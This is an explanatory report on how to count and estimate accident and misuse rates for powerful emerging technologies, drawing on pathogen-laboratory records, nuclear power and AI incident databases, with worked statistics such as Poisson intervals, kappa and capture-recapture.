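# Accident and misuse rates of powerful emerging technologies: the historical record and how to assess it

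## What the claim says and what would test it

Emerging technologies are those whose main uses are still taking shape. Some are powerful enough that a single mistake or hostile user could hurt a great many people, so it matters how often they go wrong. A technology's accident or misuse rate is the number of accidents or misuses divided by the amount of use. Regulators have good figures for airliners, but those for newer technologies are sparse or missing. Public argument tends to rely instead on a general claim about history: dangerous technologies have repeatedly had accidents and been misused, commercial and personal pressure causes this, and more powerful versions will lead to more accidents and misuse.

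People make this claim about genetic engineering, neural enhancement, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI), among others. Genetic engineering means deliberately changing an organism's DNA. Companies use it on crops, doctors use it to treat patients with inherited diseases, and laboratories use it on microbes, including some that cause disease.

Neural enhancement means using drugs, electrical or magnetic stimulation, or implants to improve memory, attention or mood in healthy people. Most of these tools began as medical treatments, so the same drug can be treatment for one person and enhancement for another.

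Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. The word covers particles that manufacturers already put into coatings and fabrics, and also hypothetical machines that would build objects molecule by molecule.

AI is software that does work that used to need human judgment. Most current systems learn from large amounts of data, and some carry out long tasks with little supervision.

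Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and nuclear power stations make useful comparisons, because people have watched both for longer and counted more carefully.

### Joy's essay and the reply

The best-known statement of the claim is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could produce "whole new classes of accidents and abuses". His main worry was that an engineered organism or a tiny machine, unlike a bomb that goes off once, might make copies of itself. He also expected individuals to be able to use these technologies, because they require knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities.

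The essay emphasized the pressures to develop new technologies. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons mostly in their own laboratories, but companies were now competing to develop the new technologies for profit. Joy also described personal motives, above all the scientist's desire to know, and quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson on the "glitter" that nuclear weapons have for those who work on them. Joy proposed relinquishment, in which societies would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons.

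Joy's essay contains little history, although its argument is now cited as a lesson of history. It mentions bacteria that became resistant to antibiotics and mosquitoes that became resistant to DDT. Its longest example is the Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany's defeat had removed its original purpose. Joy never counts accidents or calculates an accident rate. The essay includes some probabilities, such as the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction, but Joy does not derive them from a count of past events.

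John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied within weeks. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision, meaning that he followed a technology forward while ignoring the regulators, courts, protesters and customers who would act on it along the way. They wrote that forecasters tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), used nuclear power as its main example. As late as 1974, experts were predicting some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the actual number was around 100. Brown and Duguid also questioned the fear of self-replication, arguing that a replicator needs suitable surroundings, which people can often change.

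Brown and Duguid thought nanotechnology was still almost wholly on the drawing board, and they were right about self-copying machines. Pethokoukis notes in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that such machines remain science fiction, while real nanotechnology has turned out to be mostly materials science. Brown and Duguid also expected that robots' inability to learn would hold machines back for a long time, but that prediction is now out of date.

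Like Joy, Brown and Duguid expected accidents and deliberate harm, but they doubted that these would endanger humanity's existence. They also disagreed with him about the effects of commercial pressure. In their view, competition between biotechnology laboratories helps to prevent leaks, because rivals guard their work and watch each other. They cited StarLink, a genetically engineered corn that turned up in crops where it did not belong. Its licensing had earned the developer, Aventis CropScience, less than $1 million, and the clean-up was costing the firm hundreds of millions. Losses like these give a company a commercial reason to be careful. One example can't show whether commercial pressure makes a technology safer or more dangerous on balance, but it does show that the question is open.

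People still make this claim. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes globalised industries racing to introduce technologies whose impacts they barely understand. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes Joy's passage on accidents and abuses at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and applies it to AI. He fears that AI will give destructive people skills that few of them have had until now.

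### Four claims in one

What people repeat as one claim is really four:

1. Recurrence: accidents and misuse keep happening with the technology.
2. Frequency: they happen often for the amount of use.
3. Cause: commercial and personal pressure brings them about.
4. Projection: the rate so far is a guide to the rate with more powerful versions.

Recurrence is the easiest to establish, and it proves the least. A few well-documented cases of the same kind are enough, and nearly every technology in wide use has them. Airliners, for example, have crashed many times, but crashes are not frequent. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that flying has been extraordinarily safe for decades.

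To test frequency, an assessor needs a measure of use and a basis for comparison. The same article attributes roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster, and compares them with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010 alone. Nuclear power looks safe compared with coal, but it might look less so compared with wind or solar power. Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, argues that value judgments such as this choice of comparison run all through risk assessment, often without the analyst noticing, and that openly admitting them makes an assessment more useful.

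It is harder to show that pressure causes accidents. One accident at a hurried company is weak evidence, because companies are often in a hurry, including those where nothing goes wrong. A test has to compare similar workplaces under more and less pressure, adjusting for the amount of activity at each.

Nobody can test a projection directly until the more powerful version exists. An assessor can still check how well early rates predicted later ones in older technologies, and ask whether the new version would do harm in the same way as the old. Even a stable rate of small accidents may predict total harm poorly if a few very large events cause most of it. Joy disagrees with Brown and Duguid mainly on this point.

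All four claims are also too broad to test as they stand. *Social Control of Technological Risks* warns that names such as "artificial intelligence", "nanotechnology" and "genetically modified organisms" group together activities with quite different risks. An accident rate for AI as a whole would be a bit like an accident rate for vehicles that combined bicycles with oil tankers. The claims become testable when they are about a particular activity.

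### Accidents, misuse and near misses

An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as when a driver skids on ice and dents a wall. Loss of control also counts as an accident, even when no harm follows, such as when a parked car's handbrake fails and the car rolls down the street without hitting anything. For technologies that work with germs or radiation, the equivalent is loss of containment. Misuse includes causing harm on purpose, such as steering at a pedestrian. It also includes knowingly breaking the rules or medical limits that apply to a technology, such as driving drunk.

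These categories overlap. When a drunk driver hits a wall, the event is both misuse and an accident, so anyone counting events has to decide beforehand how to avoid counting it twice. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a runaway car that stops in a hedge without hurting anyone. An "incident" is any recorded accident or misuse, harmful or not.

If a driving club's members drive a million miles and have five collisions, the club's rate is five collisions per million miles. The miles are the denominator, which is the amount of activity in which a collision could have happened. Another club with five collisions would look just as bad in a local newspaper that reported only the count, but if its members drove ten million miles, its rate is a tenth as high.

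### From a count to a rate

With slightly different luck, those five collisions might have been three, or eight. Statisticians usually handle this with the Poisson distribution, a model for the number of rare events in a given amount of activity. Imagine cutting the activity into a great many small pieces. Each piece has the same tiny chance of containing an event, and an event in one piece does not change the chance in any other. If the average number of events to expect is μ, then the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them is

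P(*k*) = μ^*k* × e^(−μ) / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. With a true average of four events, the formula gives exactly four only about one time in five. Eight or more turn up about one time in twenty, with no change in the underlying danger.

An assessor has the reverse problem, knowing the count but not the true average. In an invented example, 4 events occur in 2,000 units of activity, such as patients treated or years of laboratory work. The estimated rate is 4 / 2,000, or 0.2%. The lower limit of a 95% interval for the average count is 1.09, the value at which four or more events would have only a 2.5% chance. The upper limit is 10.24, the value at which four or fewer events would have the same chance. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists these limits for small counts. Dividing both by 2,000 gives an interval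 for the rate of about 0.05% to 0.5%. The "95%" means that, over many repetitions, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

| Events in 2,000 units | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.18% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.001% to 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.01% to 0.36% |
| 4 | 0.20% | 0.05% to 0.51% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.11% to 0.65% |

The intervals are wide. With four events, the upper bound is more than nine times the lower bound. If one laboratory has had one accident and another has had six, their intervals overlap, so nobody can safely conclude from these numbers that the second is more dangerous. Having no events in 2,000 units is compatible with a true rate of 0.18%, which is close to the estimate from four events.

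Official statisticians are wary of counts this small. For data up to 2022, the US National Center for Health Statistics printed an asterisk in place of a death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, according to Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*. They also recommend the usual approximate 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, only for counts of about 100 or more. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so with three events the interval's lower limit is below zero, which is impossible for a count.

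The interval accounts only for chance variation. If one faulty batch of brakes causes a string of crashes, the events are not independent and the interval is too narrow. The calculation also assumes that every event was recorded, so under-reporting makes the whole interval too low.

### Why good figures come late

Getting a narrow interval for the rate takes a great deal of activity, and by then many people may depend on the technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this general problem in 1980, and it is now called Collingridge's dilemma. A new technology is easy to control, but too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, companies have built factories,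 and workers and customers have arranged their lives around the product.

The Poisson limits quantify the first half of the dilemma. If a developer has had no accidents in 2,000 units of activity, the true rate could still be as high as 0.18%, which at a million units a year would mean about 1,800 accidents annually. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the developer would need about 3.7 million units without an accident, and by then the technology would no longer be new.

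*Social Control of Technological Risks* cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and other natural resources, where political pressure favours the optimistic reading of uncertain evidence. In the meantime, the same pressure could favour the optimistic end of an interval as wide as 0.05% to 0.5%.

In its strongest form, the dilemma would make control of any new technology hopeless, but the same article argues that experience has been less bleak. When a new process gives off a pollutant that chemists already understand, regulators can act before people die. Operators of nuclear plants and airliners build in layers of backup without knowing every way the system could fail. Research funders can halt a line of work, as the US government did in the 2010s when it suspended funding for experiments meant to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals. Control is harder when a technology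 does harm in a new way, or when the harm depends on what millions of users choose to do with it. If a technology's main danger is a rare disaster, a few decades with few deaths may be too short a record to distinguish good management from luck.

Collingridge advised planning for being wrong. Genus and Stirling list several of his suggestions, including keeping alternatives open, choosing technologies that still work tolerably when people make mistakes, and preferring many small installations to a few very large ones. With many small plants, an operator can close one after an accident without losing the whole supply.

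## Deciding what to count and finding what the record misses

Two careful people can count the accidents in one laboratory over the same year and get different numbers if they follow different reporting rules. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has rules for research with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. Both collect accident reports, but they require reports of different accidents, as Klotz (2019) explains in the supplementary material for *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*. The select agent program doesn't require a report if a worker spills a culture inside a safety cabinet, or while wearing protective equipment that includes a powered respirator, because the pathogen has not reached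 the worker. The NIH requires a report of any spill of an organism that contains recombinant DNA, even when these protections are in place.

Suppose a laboratory spills select agents ten times in a year. The worker is fully protected in eight of the spills and unprotected in two. Six of the ten spills involve recombinant DNA, including one with an unprotected worker. The laboratory must report the two spills with an unprotected worker to the select agent programme and the six involving recombinant DNA to the NIH. One spill is reported to both, so merging the reports and removing the duplicate gives seven. The count can be two, six, seven or ten depending on which record is used, but the laboratory is equally safe in each case.

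Klotz finds the select agent rule more reasonable. It suits an assessor who wants to know how often pathogens reach workers. The NIH rule is better for studying near misses, such as a spill inside a working cabinet.

A regulator can also narrow a count by leaving out particular strains. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague caught from bacteria in his laboratory. The select agent programme covers plague bacteria but exempted the weakened strain he worked with. A count of accidents with select agents could therefore follow the rules and still omit a laboratory death from plague. The exemption was based on the assumption that the strain was not very dangerous, but it also excluded from the count the kind of event that would test that assumption.

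The design of a reporting form can also cause incidents to go uncounted. Laboratories often kill pathogens so that staff can study them in rooms with less protection, but sometimes a few survive. The select agent programme knew of 10 such failures from 2003 to 2015. Klotz reports that Congress's auditors found 11 more and pointed out that the programme's forms did not require laboratories to identify this kind of failure.

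It is often unclear what counts as one event when AI is involved. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm by an American user, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database of news stories, had 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database had only 12 matching entries for that year, but software estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful instances. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's figures on users with signs of suicidal thinking and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

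### Four kinds of record

A mandatory register lists events that the law requires people to report, which can include minor events that no journalist would write about. For example, the select agent programme received 749 incident reports from research laboratories between 2009 and 2015. But a register leaves out events that its law doesn't cover, and people may not report all the events that it does. Klotz thinks that laboratories report most select agent incidents because the FBI enforces those rules, but that reporting to the NIH has been sporadic.

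Mandatory registers for AI are narrow. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union requires providers of certain AI systems to report serious incidents, but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers, and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, the researchers knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reports.

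Literature reviews collect cases from scientific and medical journals. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events in which people accidentally or deliberately released or came into contact with especially dangerous pathogens. An earlier review of papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, had found only three of them, including Casadaban's death. Doctors have reason to publish a case like his because other doctors can learn from it, but an accident such as a dropped flask seldom merits a paper.

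News-based databases have a different bias. Manheim and Lewis note that newspapers tend to cover a laboratory accident when someone dies or there are signs of negligence. For AI, Mengesha and colleagues find that these databases favour sudden, dramatic harm reported in English over slow harm spread across many people.

Investigations can uncover events that people concealed or misunderstood. The Sunshine Project, a group opposed to biological weapons, used freedom-of-information requests to obtain accident records for 2003 to 2006. Many of the events it found are missing from the select agent programme's reports for those years. After a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, researchers took until 1994 to publish a map showing that the victims were concentrated in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory, as Öz (2026) recounts in *A Russian Lab Worker's Death Has Sparked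 Plague Fears*. But investigators look where they already suspect a problem, so their findings are a poor basis for estimating a rate.

| Kind of record | Events it tends to include | Events it tends to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory register | Minor and serious events within the law's scope | Events outside the law, and those that people fail to notice or report |
| Literature review | Unusual cases of medical or technical interest | Routine accidents |
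| News-based database | Deaths, scandals and dramatic failures | Minor events and slow, widespread harm |
| Investigation | Events that people concealed or misunderstood | Events that nobody suspected |

Combining different kinds of records gives a more complete count but still misses events. Manheim and Lewis drew on all four kinds, yet they regard their list as a lower bound for the United States, and probably a much looser one for other countries.

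### Six filters between an event and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an AI incident must pass before it appears in a public database. Most of them apply equally to laboratory incidents.

1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the harm. A US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years, believing that the bacteria were dead.
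2. **Attribution.** Somebody has to connect the harm with the technology. In a case reported to the NIH in 2006, three workers had high levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. Their university did not believe that they had caught it in the laboratory. Klotz thinks that they could hardly have caught it anywhere else.
3. **Recording.** Somebody has to make a record, and the record has to survive. A lender might replace software that penalised people in certain postcodes without anyone ever writing down the pattern.
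4. **Disclosure and reporting.** The record has to reach someone who will report it. Manheim and Lewis point out that laboratory workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing their funding, and governments fear for their reputations.
5. **Capture.** The people who run the database have to find the report. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, most of whom submit articles that they happen to read. Just 123 named people have sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.
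6. **Scope.** The event has to fit the database's definition. Casadaban's death would fail at this point in a database of select agent accidents.

Losses compound across the six filters. If 80% of events pass each one, about 26% (0.8⁶) reach the database. If half pass each one, 1.6% do.

An assessor can still tell whether accidents are becoming more common if the share that goes unrecorded stays constant. If 26% of events reach the database every year, the count is far too low but its trend is right. With a new technology, however, the filters change. If journalists become interested in AI and twice as many incidents get past the fourth filter, the count doubles even though the number of incidents that occur hasn't changed.

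### News reports and mandatory reports of driverless-car incidents

To measure how much the news misses, an assessor needs a fuller record of the same activity. California has such a record for driverless cars because companies that test them on public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database. It uses 75 incidents from the database between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 news reports about them, but the comparison starts in January 2019.

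The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Late reporting did not explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months, the highest correlation was 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

They also sorted the months in each record into phases, such as "rapid expansion", using the level and trend of the counts. The two records put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time. Chance alone would produce 9.7% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

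κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the news record was almost useless for identifying the phase.

In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless service after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the California record then fell almost to zero. In the news-based record, incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the difference could easily be chance.

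The comparison is somewhat unfair to the news because the database's incidents were not limited to California or to collisions. One was an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Comparing only collisions in California might show a closer match, but there would still be little news to compare, since the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions. The paper also counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, when there are only 74, so its exact figures should be treated with caution.

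News reports of the incidents also came late, 170 days after the event on average. A few very late articles account for much of this average, since the delay curve the researchers fitted implies that half of the reports appear within about 17 days. Because of the delay, such a database always shows too few incidents for the most recent months. Abraham and colleagues correct for this with nowcasting, which scales up recent counts based on past reporting delays. If 60% of a month's incidents have normally been reported by this point and the database contains three, the corrected count is five.

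Abraham and colleagues still think that the news is useful to people who know the industry. They could identify from the articles when Waymo first appeared in California's incidents, when Cruise expanded and when it stopped. But to interpret the counts, they assumed that no profit-seeking developer would make its cars more dangerous. An assessor testing whether commercial pressure causes accidents can't assume this.

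### Disagreement about how bad an event was

Once an incident is in a database, somebody has to judge how serious it was. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the same reports of ten incidents. They followed the same instructions to rate the severity of each incident on ten types of harm, so each reviewer made 100 ratings.

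The researchers measured agreement with a quadratically weighted kappa, which counts a gap of three grades nine times as much as a gap of one. Kappa was 0.31 for severity, which by convention is only "fair". For the level of risk under the EU's AI Act it was 0.56, or "moderate", but that figure is based on just ten pairs of ratings.

Ten incidents is a very small sample, and ten ratings of the same incident provide less information than ratings of ten different incidents. Kappa can be low when most ratings fall in the same grade, because two people would then often agree by chance. That may have happened here if most incidents involved only one or two of the ten types of harm. The pilot is a reason to have several people grade the same incidents, but it can't show how much experts disagree in general.

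MIT's tracker uses language models to grade incidents. With improved instructions, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But the researchers had improved the instructions using the same ten incidents they tested the models on, and the reviewers had not agreed closely with each other on severity.

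Grading can also go wrong in simpler ways. In the driverless-car data, Abraham and colleagues found that neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the fatal Uber crash of 2018 was graded "severe", the top grade. An assessor who counted only "severe" incidents would have found none. The grades came from a field about national security, which probably measured something other than injuries.

### Estimating the events on no list

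To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake. This method is called capture-recapture, and epidemiologists use it with lists of cases instead of catches.

Suppose that one list has *n*₁ events, another has *n*₂, and *m* events are on both. The estimated total is

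*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In an invented example, a safety regulator's list has 60 accidents and a hospital survey has 40, with 12 on both. Together, the lists contain 88 different accidents (60 + 40 − 12). The estimated total is 200 (60 × 40 / 12), so about 112 are on neither list. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. A version of the formula adjusted for small numbers gives 191, with an approximate 95% interval from 117 to 265.

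The method assumes that the lists are independent, so that an accident on the first is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. Two lists based on the same news reports break this assumption. Suppose there are 200 accidents, but newspapers report only 50. One list includes 40 of those and the other includes 30. If being on one list doesn't affect a reported accident's chance of being on the other, about 24 will be on both. The formula then gives 40 × 30 / 24, or 50.

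The estimate of 50 covers only the accidents that newspapers reported and misses the other 150. Both databases look nearly complete because the overlap between them is large. A third database built from the same newspapers would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true total of 200.

This is a practical problem for AI. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on many of the same sources. A capture-recapture estimate from the two would mostly measure how many incidents reach the news.

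Lists can also overlap too little. If doctors mainly publish cases that fall outside the official register, few events will appear in both a literature review and the register, and the estimate will be too high. Failing to recognise the same event on both lists has the same effect. If the assessor in the first example misses four of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. Matches are easy to miss in the select agent programme's reports to Congress, which Manheim and Lewis complain often lack the detail needed to establish where or when an event happened. The OECD's monitor can list one incident several times, because it may treat articles published more than four days apart as covering different events.

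### The disputed death in Siberia

Accidents are also hard to count when outsiders cannot establish whether one happened. In autumn 2026 Daria Shipilova, a 28-year-old worker at the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia, died of severe pneumonia. On 2 October, The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) gave plague as the cause, citing media reports and a regional leader. Herriman's *Russia: 189 people under observation* (2026) reports two explanations in Russian media for how she might have caught it. She had either broken a test tube in the laboratory or been infected on a recent work trip to Buryatia, near an outbreak on the Mongolian border. The second is plausible, since small wild mammals in Siberia carry the bacterium, as The Straits Times' *Dozens quarantined in Siberia after plague institute lab worker dies*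 (2026) notes.

Russian officials denied both plague and a laboratory accident. They said she had died of pneumonia of unknown cause and that tests had found no microorganisms connected with her work. *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that by 6 October they had stopped monitoring her contacts, while the World Health Organization was still asking why they had monitored nearly 200 people. Young also found that a D.N. Shipilova from the institute had co-written a study of plague bacteria published earlier that year. On 8 October the regional governor said that the worker had had community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside hospital), according to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026). On 27 October the authorities had still not disclosed what caused the pneumonia (Young,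 2026, *Russia’s plague lab mystery*).

The size of the official response suggests that somebody took plague seriously at first, but it doesn't establish the cause. Zania Stamataki, an immunologist at the University of Birmingham, told Öz that such monitoring follows a precautionary protocol. The contacts' good health doesn't settle the question either, because doctors who isolate a plague patient early can prevent any spread. A DNA match between a microbe from the patient and a strain held at the institute would be better evidence. Without that, Stamataki said, there is only "a coincidence in time rather than a demonstrated causal chain".

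How to count the case depends on what happened. If Shipilova caught plague from a broken tube, her death was a laboratory accident. If she caught it from an animal in Buryatia, it was a natural infection, even though her work had taken her there. If she had ordinary pneumonia and a tube also broke, only the breakage counts, probably as a near miss if it happened inside a working cabinet. If she had ordinary pneumonia and no tube broke, there is nothing to count.

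Manheim and Lewis exclude suspected but unconfirmed exposures during research from their totals, but they include a 1999 outbreak in the Russian town of Oblivskaya that they label an "alleged" accident. Leaving out every doubtful case favours laboratories and governments that release little information, while including every one counts rumours as accidents. An assessor can avoid both problems by giving one total with the doubtful cases and one without. A doubtful case makes almost no difference among hundreds of spills but doubles the count when only one death is confirmed.

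## Working out an accident rate: laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

Canada is one of the few countries where an assessor can divide a national count of laboratory accidents by a national amount of laboratory work. Licensed facilities there must tell the Public Health Agency when a worker may have come into contact with a regulated pathogen or toxin. Such contact is an exposure, whether or not the worker falls ill. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, count 102 possible exposure incidents in 2024, of which the agency ruled out 31. The other 71 occurred at facilities with 1,052 active licences:

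71 / 1,052 = 0.0675, or 67.5 per 1,000 licences

The 2024 rate was about a fifth higher than the 2016 to 2023 rate of 55.5 incidents per 1,000 licences, but the difference could be due to chance. The Poisson limits for a count of 71 are about 55 and 90, which gives an interval of 53 to 85 per 1,000 licences, and the earlier rate is just inside it. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 58 incidents in Canada in 2024, and chance alone would produce 71 or more in about 6% of years. Tran and colleagues used a different test and also found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.099).

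| Year | Active licences | Confirmed incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 51.5 |
| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 46.4 |
| 2018 | 985 | 94 | 95.4 |
| 2019 | 996 | 67 | 67.3 |
| 2020 | 999 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 45 | 43.8 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 40 | 38.2 |
| 2023 | 1,057 | 65 | 61.5 |
| 2024 | 1,052 | 71 | 67.5 |

The yearly figures vary more than the Poisson model predicts. At the average rate, 2018 should have had about 55 incidents, but it had 94, which would almost never happen by chance. Something else must have changed between years, such as the amount of work or people's willingness to report, so the Poisson interval is too narrow for comparing one year with another. The eight earlier rates have a standard deviation of about 19 per 1,000, and the 2024 rate is only 12 above their average, so 2024 was an ordinary year by that standard.

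The upward trend that Tran and colleagues describe starts in 2022, which had the lowest rate of the nine years, so almost any later year would look like a rise. They suggest that the rise occurred because laboratories were returning to normal work after the pandemic and the agency's webinars and inspections had taught more people to report. Either change could increase the number of reports without any increase in the risk per hour of laboratory work.

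The number of licences is also a crude denominator, because a licence may cover a small company or a busy hospital laboratory, and the agency doesn't know how many people work under each. Workers can't use the national rate to estimate their own risk, both for this reason and because rates differ widely by sector.

Few exposures lead to disease. The 71 incidents in 2024 affected 132 people but led to only one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. Over all nine years, there were 507 incidents, 14 confirmed infections and 19 suspected ones in 8,904 licence-years (a licence-year is one licence active for one year). That is 1.6 confirmed infections per 1,000 licence-years, or 3.7 if suspected infections are included.

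### Matching the count to the denominator

The United States publishes the numbers for a similar calculation, but the calculation is easy to get wrong. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 counts 273 releases, meaning events in which a select agent reached a worker or got past the primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet. At the end of that year, 230 organisations were registered to hold select agents. Dividing releases by organisations gives 1.19 releases per registered organisation.

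That figure is meaningless because 190 of the 273 reports came from laboratories that were not registered. Many of these are hospital or diagnostic laboratories that come across a select agent unexpectedly. A technician might open a patient's culture on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contains *Brucella*, a bacterium that people usually catch from livestock. Registered organisations reported 83 releases, so their rate was 83 / 230, or 0.36. Dividing all 273 reports by 230 gives a rate more than three times as high.

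The same mistake distorts the rate even more when counting people. After the releases, 945 people received medical checks, monitoring or preventive treatment, but only 69 of them were at registered organisations. Dividing 69 by the 8,902 people approved to work with select agents gives 0.8%, whereas using all 945 gives more than 10%.

The 190 releases elsewhere need a separate denominator. The number of times an unregistered laboratory identified a select agent is a better choice than the number of hospital laboratories, most of which rarely see one. The programme's percentages imply about 360 such identifications in 2024, or roughly one release for every two identifications. The reports of releases and identifications may not match case by case, since several laboratories can handle samples from one patient. Even so, staff who don't expect a dangerous pathogen seem quite likely to be exposed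 before they recognise it.

None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. The programme also reports that no laboratory worker has died since 2003 from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. Malcolm Casadaban's death from plague in 2009 doesn't contradict this, because the strain he worked with was exempt.

The American rate of 0.36 per organisation is about five times the Canadian rate of 67.5 per 1,000 licences. This does not mean that American laboratories are five times as dangerous, because the American organisations average 39 approved people each and some of their releases posed little or no risk of exposure.

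### Counting infections worldwide

Most countries publish nothing comparable, so worldwide totals come from reviews of published cases. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched PubMed and three online collections of accident and outbreak reports. They accepted sources in English, Chinese and German, and left out exposures that caused no infection. The 94 reports they kept describe 309 infected people, eight of whom died.

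A single *Salmonella* outbreak accounts for a third of the total. It infected 109 people in 38 American states, most of them students in teaching laboratories and employees of clinical ones. North America has 79% of the cases, probably more because of differences in publishing than differences in accidents. The Canadian register provides a check on the review. It recorded seven confirmed infections from 2016 to 2020 alone, whereas the review found three in Canada for the whole period from 2000. Of the infected people in the review, 2.6% died, which is probably too high an estimate for all laboratory infections because doctors are more likely to write up a death than a mild fever.

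A later review by some of the same researchers, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections in 250 reports from 2000 to 2024. It most likely found or accepted more reports from the years the earlier review covered. Otherwise, 309 infections in the first 22 years would have been followed by 403 in about three. The later review attributes 276 infections and eight deaths to research laboratories, and 227 infections and five deaths to clinical ones. Nobody can say which kind is safer without knowing how many people work in each.

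Manheim and Lewis give a different kind of total: 71 events from 1975 to 2016, including infected cattle, missing samples and attacks such as the anthrax letters of 2001. Their search was not systematic. Only about 16 events date from before 2002, which they attribute mainly to poor records for the earlier years. But American research on possible bioterror agents also expanded after 2001. With more people doing the work, the number of accidents would have risen even if the rate had stayed the same.

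### Escapes that reached the public

The virus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected laboratory workers in three places within a year of the 2003 epidemic, and in one of them it spread to other people. Blacksell and colleagues list single cases in Singapore in August 2003 and Taiwan that December, neither of which spread. In Beijing in April 2004, two researchers caught the virus from samples that had not been fully inactivated, according to American government auditors whom Klotz cites. They infected others, and one researcher's mother died. Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases in all and 747 people exposed. Manheim and Lewis found one source reporting six people infected outside the laboratory and another reporting 11.

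In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock, broke out near the British research site at Pirbright. Two laboratories there shared a drainage system. One treated its waste with citric acid, which its operators knew would not kill all the virus, and relied on a later disinfection stage to kill the rest. Nobody had properly inspected or maintained the old pipes between the two stages, and they very probably leaked. The virus reached four farm sites. Farmers lost their herds, and Britain's meat exports were restricted for months.

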